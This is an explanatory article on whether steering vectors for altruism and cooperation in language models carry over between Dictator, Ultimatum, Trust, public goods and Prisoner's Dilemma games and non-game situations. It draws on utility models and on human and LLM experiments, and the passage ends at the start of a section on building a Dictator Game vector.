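# Do moral steering vectors transfer between dilemmas, economic games and situations that are not games?

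## Steering vectors, moral dilemmas and the games used to test them

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change its behavior without retraining it or rewording the prompt. Researchers have built vectors for sentiment, flattery, refusal and many other traits. Some newer vectors target morally relevant traits, such as altruism and cooperation, and researchers usually test these on the small money games that economists use to study how people treat each other.

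Suppose such a vector makes a model give a stranger $50 out of $100 instead of $20. If the same vector also makes the model pay into a common fund, reject another player's unfair split, or return a lost wallet, it would seem to represent something like a moral disposition. If it doesn't, it may only make the model answer "50" when a prompt mentions dividing $100. The results so far are mixed, and interpreting them requires some knowledge of how the vectors work and of the rules of each game.

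### From activations to a steering vector

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a list of numbers called activations. The list has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, and 4,096 in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. The model is a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream, so anything a researcher adds to it at layer 20 becomes part of the input to layer 21 and every later layer. After the last layer, a final step converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

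To find something useful to add, researchers compare two sets of examples that differ in the trait of interest. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions with two possible answers. They ran the model on each question twice, once with the letter of the answer that showed the trait at the end and once with the letter of the opposite answer, and recorded the activations at that letter. Then they averaged the differences over many questions. Write h₊ for the activations at a chosen layer on examples with the trait, and h₋ for those on examples without it. The vector is

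v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

and the usual name for this recipe is difference in means. The averaging does real work. The topic and wording of a question appear on both sides and cancel, while whatever separates the two sets consistently stays in. That includes things nobody intended: if the generous examples all happen to contain larger numbers than the selfish ones, "larger number" is in the vector too.

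To steer, the researcher runs the model on a new prompt and replaces the activations h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the trait, a negative α pushes it away, and a larger absolute value pushes it harder.

Suppose a model's residual stream holds only two numbers. On two generous answers the activations are (4, 1) and (6, 3), with a mean of (5, 2). On two selfish answers they are (1, 2) and (3, 4), with a mean of (2, 3). The steering vector is the difference between the means, (3, −1). If a new prompt produces the activations (2, 2), steering with α = 1 changes them to (5, 1), and α = −1 changes them to (−1, 3). The effect on the model's behaviour depends on how the later layers use the two numbers. If they produce the generous answer whenever the first number exceeds the second, steering with α = 1 makes the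 model answer generously. But if the answer to another question depends on the first number plus three times the second, steering doesn't change it, because that sum is 8 both before and after.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. The method needs only one pair of prompts. For example, they subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to the model's activations on other prompts. Panickssery and colleagues, whose paper is often cited as Rimsky and colleagues (2024), used hundreds of pairs instead and called their method contrastive activation addition. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) used steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy and called them persona vectors. Sun and Zhang (2026) applied that approach to economic games in *Persona Vectors in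 Games*.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A direction found by averaging is hard to interpret, because many concepts share the same few thousand numbers. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many have a recognisable meaning. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary 64 times as large as the activation list, or about 262,000 features in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. One feature in layer 23 raises the probability of the tokens "split" and "50", and another in layer 28 raises the probability of "zero" and "0". To build a steering vector, they measured how much more active each selected feature was when the prompt described the model as a "generous" decision maker than when the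 same prompt said "selfish". They multiplied each feature's direction by that difference and added up the products. The sum serves as v in h′ = h + αv, with the advantage that a researcher can inspect the features that make it up and leave some out.

### Measuring the push

Values of α can't be compared directly across studies, because they multiply vectors of different lengths. Zhang and colleagues compare α = 1 with α = −1, and Sun and Zhang mostly stay between −3 and 3. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) uses a vector of length one and values of α as high as 40. In all of these studies, steering too strongly makes the text incoherent. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos got coherent continuations at α = −5, visibly worse ones at +10, and repetition from 20 upwards in either direction.

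The studies also recorded the model's choice in two ways. Sun and Zhang let the model write an answer and had a second model extract the decision. Zhang and colleagues took the ten most likely next tokens, kept those that named a valid amount, rescaled their probabilities to sum to one and used them to compute the average amount. If the rescaled probabilities were 0.6 for "50", 0.1 for "40" and 0.3 for "0", the recorded gift would be $34, which the model might never write.

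Where the choice is between two actions, researchers often work with log odds. If p is the probability of cooperating, the log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). An even chance has log odds of 0, a probability of 0.9 has 2.2, 0.99 has 4.6 and 0.999 has 6.9. The scale stretches out the regions near 0 and 1, where probabilities bunch together. A push that adds 2 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 7.4 wherever it starts, but the effect on the probability varies enormously:

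| Probability before | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 0.9986 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | −4.9 | 0.007 |

Counting only the choices would show a large effect in the top row and almost none in the other two, though the push is the same in all three. Comparisons between games can mislead in the same way, because the same push can change choices by very different amounts if the model nearly always cooperates in one game but is less consistent in another.

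Log odds are also the natural scale for measuring a vector's effect. In the two-number model above, if the log odds of the generous answer are the first number minus the second, each unit of α adds 4 to them, whatever the prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) bases its account of steering on a similar link between a direction and the log odds of a concept. In real models, the effect is additive only up to a point. On the Prisoner's Dilemma prompts of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, the unsteered model put a probability of 0.607 on defecting. This rose to 0.995 at α = −5 and levelled off near 0.996 at α = −10. In log odds, the first five units of strength added almost 5 and the next five only about 0.2. Had the effect been additive throughout, the probability would have reached 0.99996. As probabilities, 0.996 and 0.99996 look nearly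 identical, so the levelling off is clear only in log odds.

### The games

Most of these games come from experiments with people. *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies* (Bartoš and Levely, 2023) gives the standard rules and what a purely selfish player would do. In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so. Several of the games that researchers use to test steering are not social dilemmas.

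The **Dictator Game** is a one-sided allocation. One player, the dictator, receives $100 and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. If the dictator gives x, the payoffs are 100 − x and x, so the total stays at $100. A selfish dictator gives nothing, but people give about 28% on average, according to the meta-analysis that Zhang and colleagues cite. Because the recipient cannot retaliate or reward, economists usually read the gift as altruism, although Bartoš and Levely note that it could also come from a dislike of inequality or a wish to follow a norm. Some versions change the price of giving, so that each dollar the dictator gives up becomes 25 cents or four dollars for the recipient.

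**The Ultimatum Game** is a bargaining game in which the second player has a veto. The proposer offers a split of $100, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this offers the smallest amount possible. In experiments with people, most proposers offer more than that, and many responders reject low offers. Rejecting a split of 80 to 20 costs the responder $20 and the proposer $80. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* presents this as a sacrifice made to punish the proposer. Researchers can also ask responders for their minimum acceptable offer instead of showing them a single offer. A proposer's offer is harder to interpret than a dictator's, because a proposer may offer $50 out of kindness or out of fear that the responder will reject $20.

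In the **Trust Game**, an investor has $100 and sends some part of it, x, to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee then returns any part y of the 3x. The investor ends with 100 − x + y and the trustee with 3x − y. (In the version that Bartoš and Levely treat as standard, the trustee also starts with money, but the steering studies usually leave that out.) If the investor sends everything and the trustee returns half, each ends with $150. But a selfish trustee returns nothing, so a selfish investor who foresees this sends nothing, and the two end with $100 and $0. The game is therefore a social dilemma played in turns. The investor's choice also depends on a forecast, because sending money can be selfish if the trustee is likely to return enough. Across many experiments, people send about 50% and trustees return about 37% of what they receive. On those averages,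 an investor who sends $50 gets $55.50 back. Sun and Zhang have the model play the investor, as do Zhang and colleagues.

**The public goods game** is a social dilemma for a group. For example, four players might start with 20 tokens each, and every token put into the common fund pays 0.4 tokens to each player, including the contributor. A contributor loses 0.6 tokens for each one put in, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A single free-rider among three full contributors ends with 20 + 24 = 44, and the others end with 24. The return varies between studies. In the prompt that Zhang and colleagues use, each of four players receives half of the total, so full cooperation doubles everyone's $20. The dilemma exists whenever each token put in returns less than 1 token to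 the contributor but more than 1 to the group as a whole. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the game as a model of the tragedy of the commons, in which open access ruins a shared resource such as a pasture.

With only two players, the public goods game reduces to **the Prisoner's Dilemma**, the best known of the social dilemmas. The players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos use, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting therefore gives a player more whatever the other does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 when they could have had 3.

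**The Stag Hunt** looks similar, but a selfish player has no reason to abandon a partner who is hunting the stag. Two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 each. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. The only reason to choose the hare is doubt about the other player. With these payoffs, hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the other player hunts it exceeds 75%. The Stag Hunt is a coordination game and, by the definition above, not a social dilemma.

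Lekeas and Stamatopoulos add two more games of the same size. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to go to the same event but prefer different ones. In Matching Pennies, one player wins whatever the other loses. Neither game has an obviously moral choice, which makes them useful for comparison. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the player whose action is listed first.

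| Game | Both choose the first action | First action against second | Second action against first | Both choose the second action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (Cooperate, Defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt (Stag, Hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Battle of the Sexes (Opera, Football) | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Matching Pennies (Heads, Tails) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

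Sun and Zhang use two further games of their own. In the Apology Game, the model has caused another agent to lose $100 and decides how much compensation to pay, from nothing to $100. This is a Dictator Game in which the model has already wronged the recipient. In the Overfishing Game, two agents each take fish from a lake, and the stock collapses if together they take more than 100. This resembles a tragedy of the commons but is not quite a social dilemma, because if the other agent takes 50 and a collapse leaves both with nothing, the selfish choice is also to take exactly 50.

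### Two meanings of "moral dilemma"

In this field, "moral dilemma" can mean either a short written story that poses a moral choice or a game in which a player's payoff conflicts with someone else's, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) tests steered models on stories, including one about a car that must swerve towards schoolchildren or an elderly person and one about experimental drugs that might cure either flu or a lethal disease. Unlike the games, the stories have no payoff table or opponent, and the answer may be a rating, a yes or no, or a paragraph of advice.

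The stories also differ in what is at stake. In the car dilemma, the person deciding has nothing to gain and must choose between two harms. The 50 dilemmas from which Sun and Zhang extracted their altruism vector are closer to daily life. They had another language model write them, on subjects such as charitable giving, helping coworkers and volunteering time, where doing good means giving something up. That is roughly the conflict in the Dictator Game. A vector from stories about cars and drugs would probably be much less likely to affect how a model divides $100, since nothing in those stories sets self-interest against generosity.

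### Three directions of transfer

Researchers extract a vector from one task, the source task, and test it on a different one, the target task. The vector transfers if it changes behaviour in the target task in the way expected from the supposed disposition, and does so more than control vectors do. A typical control is a random direction of the same length. Controls are necessary because adding a large enough vector in any direction disturbs a model's output. The three random directions that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tried also shifted the model's choice, though erratically and with no consistent sign. Transfer may be unreliable even between closely related tasks. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes effects that vary from one example to the next and vectors that generalise poorly when the prompt changes.

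Work on moral vectors has tested transfer in three directions, mostly from one game to another. Zhang and colleagues extracted a vector from the Dictator Game and applied it to the Ultimatum, Trust and public goods games. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied one from the Prisoner's Dilemma to the other three games in the payoff table above.

In Sun and Zhang's experiment, the model first responds in prose to a written dilemma and later has to name an amount of money or pick an action in a game, so the vector must carry over from prose responses to choices. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes a similar test. It applies a steering method evaluated on text generation to the Dictator Game and both roles of the Ultimatum Game, on the grounds that success in text generation does not guarantee success in these games.

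The remaining direction is from games to situations that are not games, such as finding a lost wallet. A vector that raises giving in the Dictator Game would also have to make the model return the wallet, even though the wallet prompt includes no payoffs or second player waiting for a share, and may not require a numerical answer. Using games as an easy way to measure or adjust a model's moral character depends on this kind of transfer, because few of the moral choices a deployed model faces come with stated payoffs.

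## What the same moral disposition should do in each game

A vector that carried a moral disposition from one game to another would raise the answers in some games and lower them in others. A more altruistic player names a larger number as the dictator in the Dictator Game, but a smaller one when four players draw tokens from a shared resource. In the Ultimatum Game, an altruistic responder accepts low offers that a fair-minded responder would reject. To test for transfer, a researcher has to work out how the supposed disposition would change the answer in each game. Economists have simple formulas for this, one for altruism and one for a dislike of inequality.

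### Altruism

An altruist cares about other people's payoffs as well as their own:

U = own payoff + w × (the other players' payoffs added together)

The weight w is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for someone who values a stranger's dollar as much as their own. The player chooses the action with the highest U.

In the public goods game with a return of 0.4, each token put in costs the contributor 0.6 and gives the other three players 1.2 in total. An altruist contributes when 1.2w ≥ 0.6, or w ≥ 0.5, whatever the others do. Zhang and colleagues use a return of 0.5, so putting in a dollar costs 50 cents and gives the others $1.50, which lowers the threshold to 1/3.

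In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, an altruist cooperates if the weight w they put on the other player's payoff is high enough, and the threshold depends on what the other player does. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so the altruist cooperates at w ≥ 2/3. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so w ≥ 1/4 is enough. It takes less altruism to cooperate with a defector because the altruist gives up 1 and the other player gains 4, while cooperating with a cooperator means giving up 2 so that the other player gains 3. An altruist who thinks the other player will cooperate with probability q needs w ≥ (1 + q) / (4 − q), which is 0.43 when q = 0.5.

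Other payoffs can reverse this order. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with penalties. Each player loses 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 10. The thresholds in this game are 1/4 against a cooperator and 2/3 against a defector, exactly the other way round. A prediction about the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore has to specify the payoffs.

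This formula fits the Dictator Game poorly. Giving a dollar costs the player a dollar, so an altruist gives nothing if w is below 1 and everything if it is above 1. Real players often give something in between, and a more realistic formula would count each further dollar as worth less to a player who already has many. The simple formula does better when the price of giving changes. If the recipient gets four dollars for each dollar given up, the altruist gives when w > 1/4, and if the recipient gets 25 cents, only when w > 4. The same reasoning applies to an investor in the Trust Game who expects nothing back. The amount sent is tripled, so the investor sends everything when w > 1/3.

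In the Ultimatum Game, a responder who accepts an offer of s out of 100 has a utility of s + w(100 − s), and one who rejects it has a utility of 0. An altruist accepts any offer, even 0, because rejecting would hurt the proposer and help nobody. In the Stag Hunt, altruism makes a player more willing to hunt the stag. A selfish player needs to be 75% sure that the other player will hunt it too, and this threshold falls to 50% for a player with w = 0.5.

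All of these choices jump at a threshold, but in some games the best choice changes gradually with w. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tests language models on a game in which each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a common resource. Each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025X, where X is the group's total. If all four players have the same w, each takes 92 / (5 + 3w) tokens, which falls from 18.4 for selfish players (w = 0) to 11.5 at w = 1. More altruistic players therefore take fewer tokens in this game, but not zero, because a group that takes nothing earns nothing.

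### Inequality aversion

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a different formula, for people who dislike unequal outcomes:

U = own payoff − α × (how far behind the player is) − β × (how far ahead the player is)

With more than two players, the model averages the gaps over all the other players. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α), and that β is at least 0 and below 1. They consider β = 1 implausible because someone with that value would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead by a dollar.

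A responder with α = 0.5 who accepts 25 out of 100 ends up 50 behind the proposer. The utility is 25 − 0.5 × 50 = 0, the same as from rejecting, so this responder rejects anything below 25. In general, the minimum acceptable offer is α / (1 + 2α) of the total, which is a third at α = 1, 44% at α = 4, and always less than half.

Giving away a dollar leaves an inequality-averse dictator one dollar poorer but reduces their lead by two, so giving is worthwhile if β > 0.5. The dictator then gives exactly half, since giving more would mean falling behind. If the recipient gets four dollars for each dollar given, β > 0.2 is enough, but the dictator stops at $20, when both players have $80. An altruist with w > 1/4 would give all $100. The two dispositions can therefore lead to the same gift in the ordinary Dictator Game but different gifts when the price of giving changes.

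In the public goods game with a return of 0.4, suppose the other three players contribute everything. Holding back one token gains the player 0.6 but puts them one token further ahead of each of the others, so they contribute fully if β ≥ 0.6. If even one of the three free-rides, contributing means falling behind that person, and no player who fits Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions will contribute. Similarly, in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's payoffs, the player cooperates with a cooperator if β ≥ 0.4 and never cooperates with a defector.

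Because β can't exceed α, the formula also links games that seem unrelated. Anyone with β ≥ 0.6, enough to contribute to this public good, has an α of at least 0.6 too, and so rejects ultimatum offers below about 27. A player with α = 0.5, who rejects only offers below 25, may split a dictator's endowment if β is exactly at the limit but can't be a contributor. (At β = 0.5 the dictator is indifferent between all gifts up to half.)

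| Decision | Altruist | Inequality-averse player |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator, $100 | Gives nothing if w < 1, everything if w > 1 | Gives half if β > 0.5 |
| Dictator, each dollar becomes four | Gives everything if w > 1/4 | Gives $20 if β > 0.2 |
| Ultimatum responder | Accepts every offer | Rejects shares below α / (1 + 2α) |
| Trust investor who expects nothing back | Sends everything if w > 1/3 | Sends $25 if β > 1/4 |
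| Public goods, return of 0.4 | Contributes if w ≥ 0.5 | Contributes if β ≥ 0.6 and the others do |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (3, 0, 5, 1), against a cooperator | Cooperates if w ≥ 2/3 | Cooperates if β ≥ 0.4 |
| The same, against a defector | Cooperates if w ≥ 1/4 | Never cooperates |

Both formulas are rough. In one dictator experiment that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, about 20% of people gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave something in between. Their formula can't produce the in-between gifts unless the dislike of being ahead grows faster than the lead. It also uses α for two different motives, since a responder who is behind may dislike the unequal outcome itself or want to punish an unkind proposer.

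Still, the theory explains how people with fixed dispositions can behave in opposite ways. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment by Fehr and Gächter with four players and a return of 0.4, in which the same people played with and without the chance to pay to punish others. In the final round without punishment, most contributed close to nothing, but with punishment about 80% contributed everything. From ultimatum results, Fehr and Schmidt had estimated that 40% of people have β = 0.6 and the rest have less. The chance that four random players all have β = 0.6 is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, so without punishment cooperation should nearly always collapse. With punishment, a single player who minds enough about falling behind can keep the others contributing, and by their calculation 61% of groups can sustain full cooperation.

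### Which choices a vector should change

Suppose a vector raises a model's w from 0.4 to 0.55. In the public goods game with a return of 0.4, the model goes from contributing nothing to contributing everything. With a return of 0.5, it was already contributing, so nothing changes. In the dictator game, it gives nothing at either value of w, unless each dollar given becomes four, in which case it gives everything at both. As the responder in the ultimatum game, it accepts every offer at both values. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, its choice changes only if its estimate of the chance that the other player cooperates is between 43% and 77%.

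A researcher who tested this vector only on dictators, responders and investors would find no effect and might conclude that altruism hadn't transferred. A null result can refute transfer only if the disposition should have changed that choice. But anyone who can pick w after seeing the results can explain away every null result, so it helps to estimate w first, for example by finding how much the recipient must get per dollar given before the unsteered model starts to give. A dictator who starts giving when the recipient gets two dollars for each dollar given has a w of about 0.5.

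Log odds also help because they can reveal an effect of steering that is too weak to change the choice. Against a cooperator in the same Prisoner's Dilemma, the altruist's utility from cooperating minus that from defecting is 3w − 2, which rises from −0.8 to −0.35 as w rises from 0.4 to 0.55. The model should still defect, but its log odds should move towards cooperation if they follow the difference in utility.

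The ultimatum responder's choices are especially useful for finding out what a vector represents. A vector that raises dictators' gifts might make the model more altruistic or more averse to inequality. Altruism should lower the responder's minimum acceptable offer, or leave it unchanged if it is already as low as possible, whereas a general dislike of inequality should raise it. A vector that affects only β, the dislike of being ahead, would not change how the responder reacts to low offers, so an unchanged minimum fits several explanations.

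### How consistent people are

Fehr and Schmidt suggested testing their theory by having the same people play several games, estimating each person's α and β from one game and using them to predict what that person does in the others. This is close to a transfer test for people. Later studies have tested a simpler version, which is whether people who are more generous or cooperative than others in one game are also more so in the next.

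People usually behave consistently across laboratory games. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) called a general willingness to give something up to benefit others the "cooperative phenotype". *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* studied this in more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, and found that cooperation was stable across settings and over time. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* tested the same people in ten situations, including ones about generosity, trust, free-riding and punishment. Individuals tended to behave consistently, and different aspects of cooperativeness were correlated.

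Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, compared behaviour in games with behaviour outside them. They recruited 363 people in London, mostly current and former students, who came to the laboratory on three days. On the second day they played seven dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. On the third they did an unrelated task and collected £30 in cash. As they left, a research assistant asked each participant to do one of five things: help carry boxes, lend a phone, or give money to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself. Participants didn't know this request was part of the experiment.

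Two-thirds of the correlations between decisions in different games were statistically significant, and a few exceeded 0.4. But only one of the 48 correlations between games and field behaviour was significant, a correlation of 0.54 between sending money in the Trust Game and giving to the children's charity. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce two or three significant correlations in 48. Decisions in the games predicted people's own reports of past good deeds little better, with no correlation above 0.2.

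The field samples were small, though, with 44 to 73 people in each situation. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the study would usually miss a weak relationship, and there may well be one. In the published version, Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019) also reviewed earlier research and found an average correlation of 0.14 between games and field behaviour, with about 40% of the reported correlations significant. Even that average may be too high if researchers tend to publish positive results.

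Among the ultimatum responders in London, people who were more likely to accept offers tended to give less in other games. Altruism predicts the opposite, but inequality aversion predicts roughly this pattern, since its β ≤ α assumption links generosity to rejection. However, around one in seven people rejected an equal split of £5 each, which neither formula can explain, so some of the rejections may have been mistakes. Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) found in *Is costly punishment altruistic?* that people chosen for exceptional altruism outside the laboratory rejected unfair offers no more often than a control group did. Rejection seems to be a poor measure of altruism in people, whatever its relation to fairness.

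All these correlations are between people, while a steering experiment compares the same model with and without the vector. That generous people also contribute to public goods doesn't necessarily mean that making a model more generous will make it contribute. The correlations also may not come from a moral disposition. People who understand the rules better, or who care more about what the experimenter thinks, might behave differently from others in several games, much as a vector that makes a model favour larger numbers might raise both gifts and contributions.

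The human results are still a reason to think transfer is possible, since a model trained on human writing may have learned that generous people also tend to cooperate. Given the same results, if a vector from the Dictator Game failed to make a model return a lost wallet, that would be no more surprising than someone who gives generously in that game not giving to a charity collector. The failure also wouldn't show that the vector had no effect on other games.

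### How unsteered models behave

The predictions above assume that a player responds to payoffs, but language models often respond at least as much to the game's format and story, even without steering.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on two repeated two-player games, a Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, in an environment called MoralSim. Each game had a neutral version and three versions with moral stakes, in which business partners had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully, rival AI companies could violate users' privacy, or manufacturers could pollute. The opponent always cooperated or always defected, and in half the conditions a low payoff ended the game early. The table gives the average percentage of cooperative choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the average percentage of the endowment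 contributed in the public goods game, calculated from the paper's detailed results for six of the models.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma, neutral | Public goods, neutral | Prisoner's Dilemma, moral | Public goods, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 32 | 57 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 32 | 50 | 86 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 | 47 | 38 | 74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 24 | 24 | 73 |
| o3-mini | 33 | 7 | 16 | 77 |
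| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 |

With a moral framing, every model cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the public goods game. Backmann and colleagues suggest this is because the public goods game allows partial contributions, and because the Prisoner's Dilemma prompt spells out every action and outcome, which may make defection look like a legitimate option. When they counted only full contributions, GPT-4o's score fell markedly but Llama's and DeepSeek-R1's barely changed, so partial contributions explain the gap for some models but not others.

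Averaged over both games, the moral framings raised cooperation in all nine models, but the averages can hide opposite effects. The framings raised o3-mini's cooperation from 7% to 77% in the public goods game but lowered it from 33% to 16% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The decrease is less certain, because o3-mini's neutral scores in that game varied greatly between runs. Still, a researcher who treated the moral framing as a "moral vector" would see large transfer to the public goods game and the opposite effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma for this model.

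Payoffs explain only part of this. In the privacy version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, if only one company violates privacy, it takes a quarter of the users from its rival. Its gain equals the rival's loss, so an altruist cooperates with a cooperator only at w ≥ 1. That threshold is high, so low cooperation there isn't surprising. But the contract version of the public goods game has the same threshold. Partners pool the earnings they report and split them equally, with nothing added, so each dollar reported costs one partner 50 cents and gives the other 50 cents. GPT-4o still reported at least 98% of its earnings, even to a partner who always reported nothing. It seems to have been keeping a promise, a motive that neither formula includes.

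The response to the opponent also varied. In the neutral public goods game without the risk of early termination, Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed 91% when playing with a cooperator and 7% with a defector, much as an inequality-averse player would. In the privacy version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 40% of the time with a cooperator and 75% with a defector. An altruist would also cooperate more with a defector, since with the payoffs in one of the prompts this requires only w ≥ 0.22. But the 40% is an average of five runs, two with complete cooperation and three with none, and because the game was repeated, GPT-4o may have been trying to get the defector to cooperate.

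A model can also behave very differently in two public goods games. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens per round. In each round, the players could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. DeepSeek-V3 contributed 14.3 tokens on average, or 72%. In MoralSim's neutral public goods game, it contributed less than 3%, even though half of its opponents always cooperated. The games differed in the number of players, the possibility of punishment and the behaviour of the other players, and an altruistic or inequality-averse player would respond to some of these differences too.

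Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, contributed less than conventional models. The four conventional models averaged between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens, and none ever counted as a free-rider (a player who contributes 5 tokens or fewer). OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and was a free-rider 69% of the time, while o1-preview averaged 9.2 tokens and was a free-rider 51% of the time. But as o3-mini's reasoning setting went from low to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, though its share of free-riding also rose, from 7% to 30%. The comparison between model families can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in other ways.

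Small changes in wording can also matter. When Backmann and colleagues paraphrased two of their prompts, cooperation changed by only 1.8 percentage points on average. But Montero-Porras and colleagues found much greater sensitivity when they added a pre-filled answer, such as "Your extraction this round: 18", followed by a sentence saying that the player could change it. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, on the common resource game and on one in which four players must contribute 60 tokens between them to secure a public good. They measured the probability of each answer directly, as Zhang and colleagues did in their steering work. In both games, the models gave extra probability to the pre-filled number, whether it was cooperative or harmful. Inviting the model to "select whatever number you prefer" weakened the effect in both games. Wording closer to an instruction strengthened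 it in the resource game but not in the contribution game. A change in wording could take the same model from following the pre-filled number to almost ignoring it.

Some models cooperate even when cooperation helps nobody. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had groups of six play a ten-round game. Each player starts with 40 units and can pay 0, 2 or 4 per round into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose it with a known probability. When that probability is below one half, the group does best if nobody pays. When it is above one half, the group does best if the pool reaches exactly 120, for example if each player pays 20.

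When the risk is zero, a contribution destroys money. A selfish player and an altruist would both pay nothing, and an inequality-averse player would match the others' contributions only if β ≥ 1, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out. Yet four of the five models contributed at zero risk, and four contributed roughly an equal share at every positive risk. When Huynh and colleagues asked separately which strategy paid better, several models could work it out, but they still contributed about the same amount. Telling the models that only their own cash payoff mattered reduced most of the contributions at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then went from paying little at low risk to paying its fair share at high risk. For the others, paying an equal share looks more like a habit that the prompt triggers than concern for the group. If a steering vector strengthened that habit, it would raise contributions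 here and in an ordinary public goods game without making the model more altruistic.

Han and colleagues multiplied every penalty in their Prisoner's Dilemma by the same factor, which they varied from 0.01 to 1,000. This does not change the thresholds for w, α and β, so neither altruism nor inequality aversion predicts any change in behaviour. But all five models changed their behaviour, in different directions and by very different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate stayed between 37% and 45%, while Grok 4.20's ranged from 27% to 91%.

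Han and colleagues also began each prompt with either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish, and Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 did so at every scale. Han and colleagues leave the cause open. The game is set in a criminal interrogation, so the models may have taken "cooperative" to mean helpful to the police. The same reversal could affect steering, because Zhang and colleagues built their vector from prompts describing the model as "generous" or "selfish". In a format like this one, a vector built from such labels could have the opposite effect to the one its name suggests.

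## From the Dictator Game to the ultimatum, public goods and trust games

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer between games, applying their Dictator Game vector while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played the Ultimatum, Trust and public goods games. Adding the vector made the model offer, contribute and invest more, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Adding it also made the model demand more for itself as an ultimatum responder, which an altruist would not do. Something carries over between these games, but it could be a preference for equal outcomes or just a habit of answering "half".

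### Building the vector

In the neutral prompt, the model is a decision maker paired with another player and has to divide $100 by writing a whole number x, the amount the other player gets. Two other versions differ only in describing the model as "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker". The average gift was 46.4% of the money with the neutral prompt, 49.1% with the generous one and 22.1% with the selfish one.

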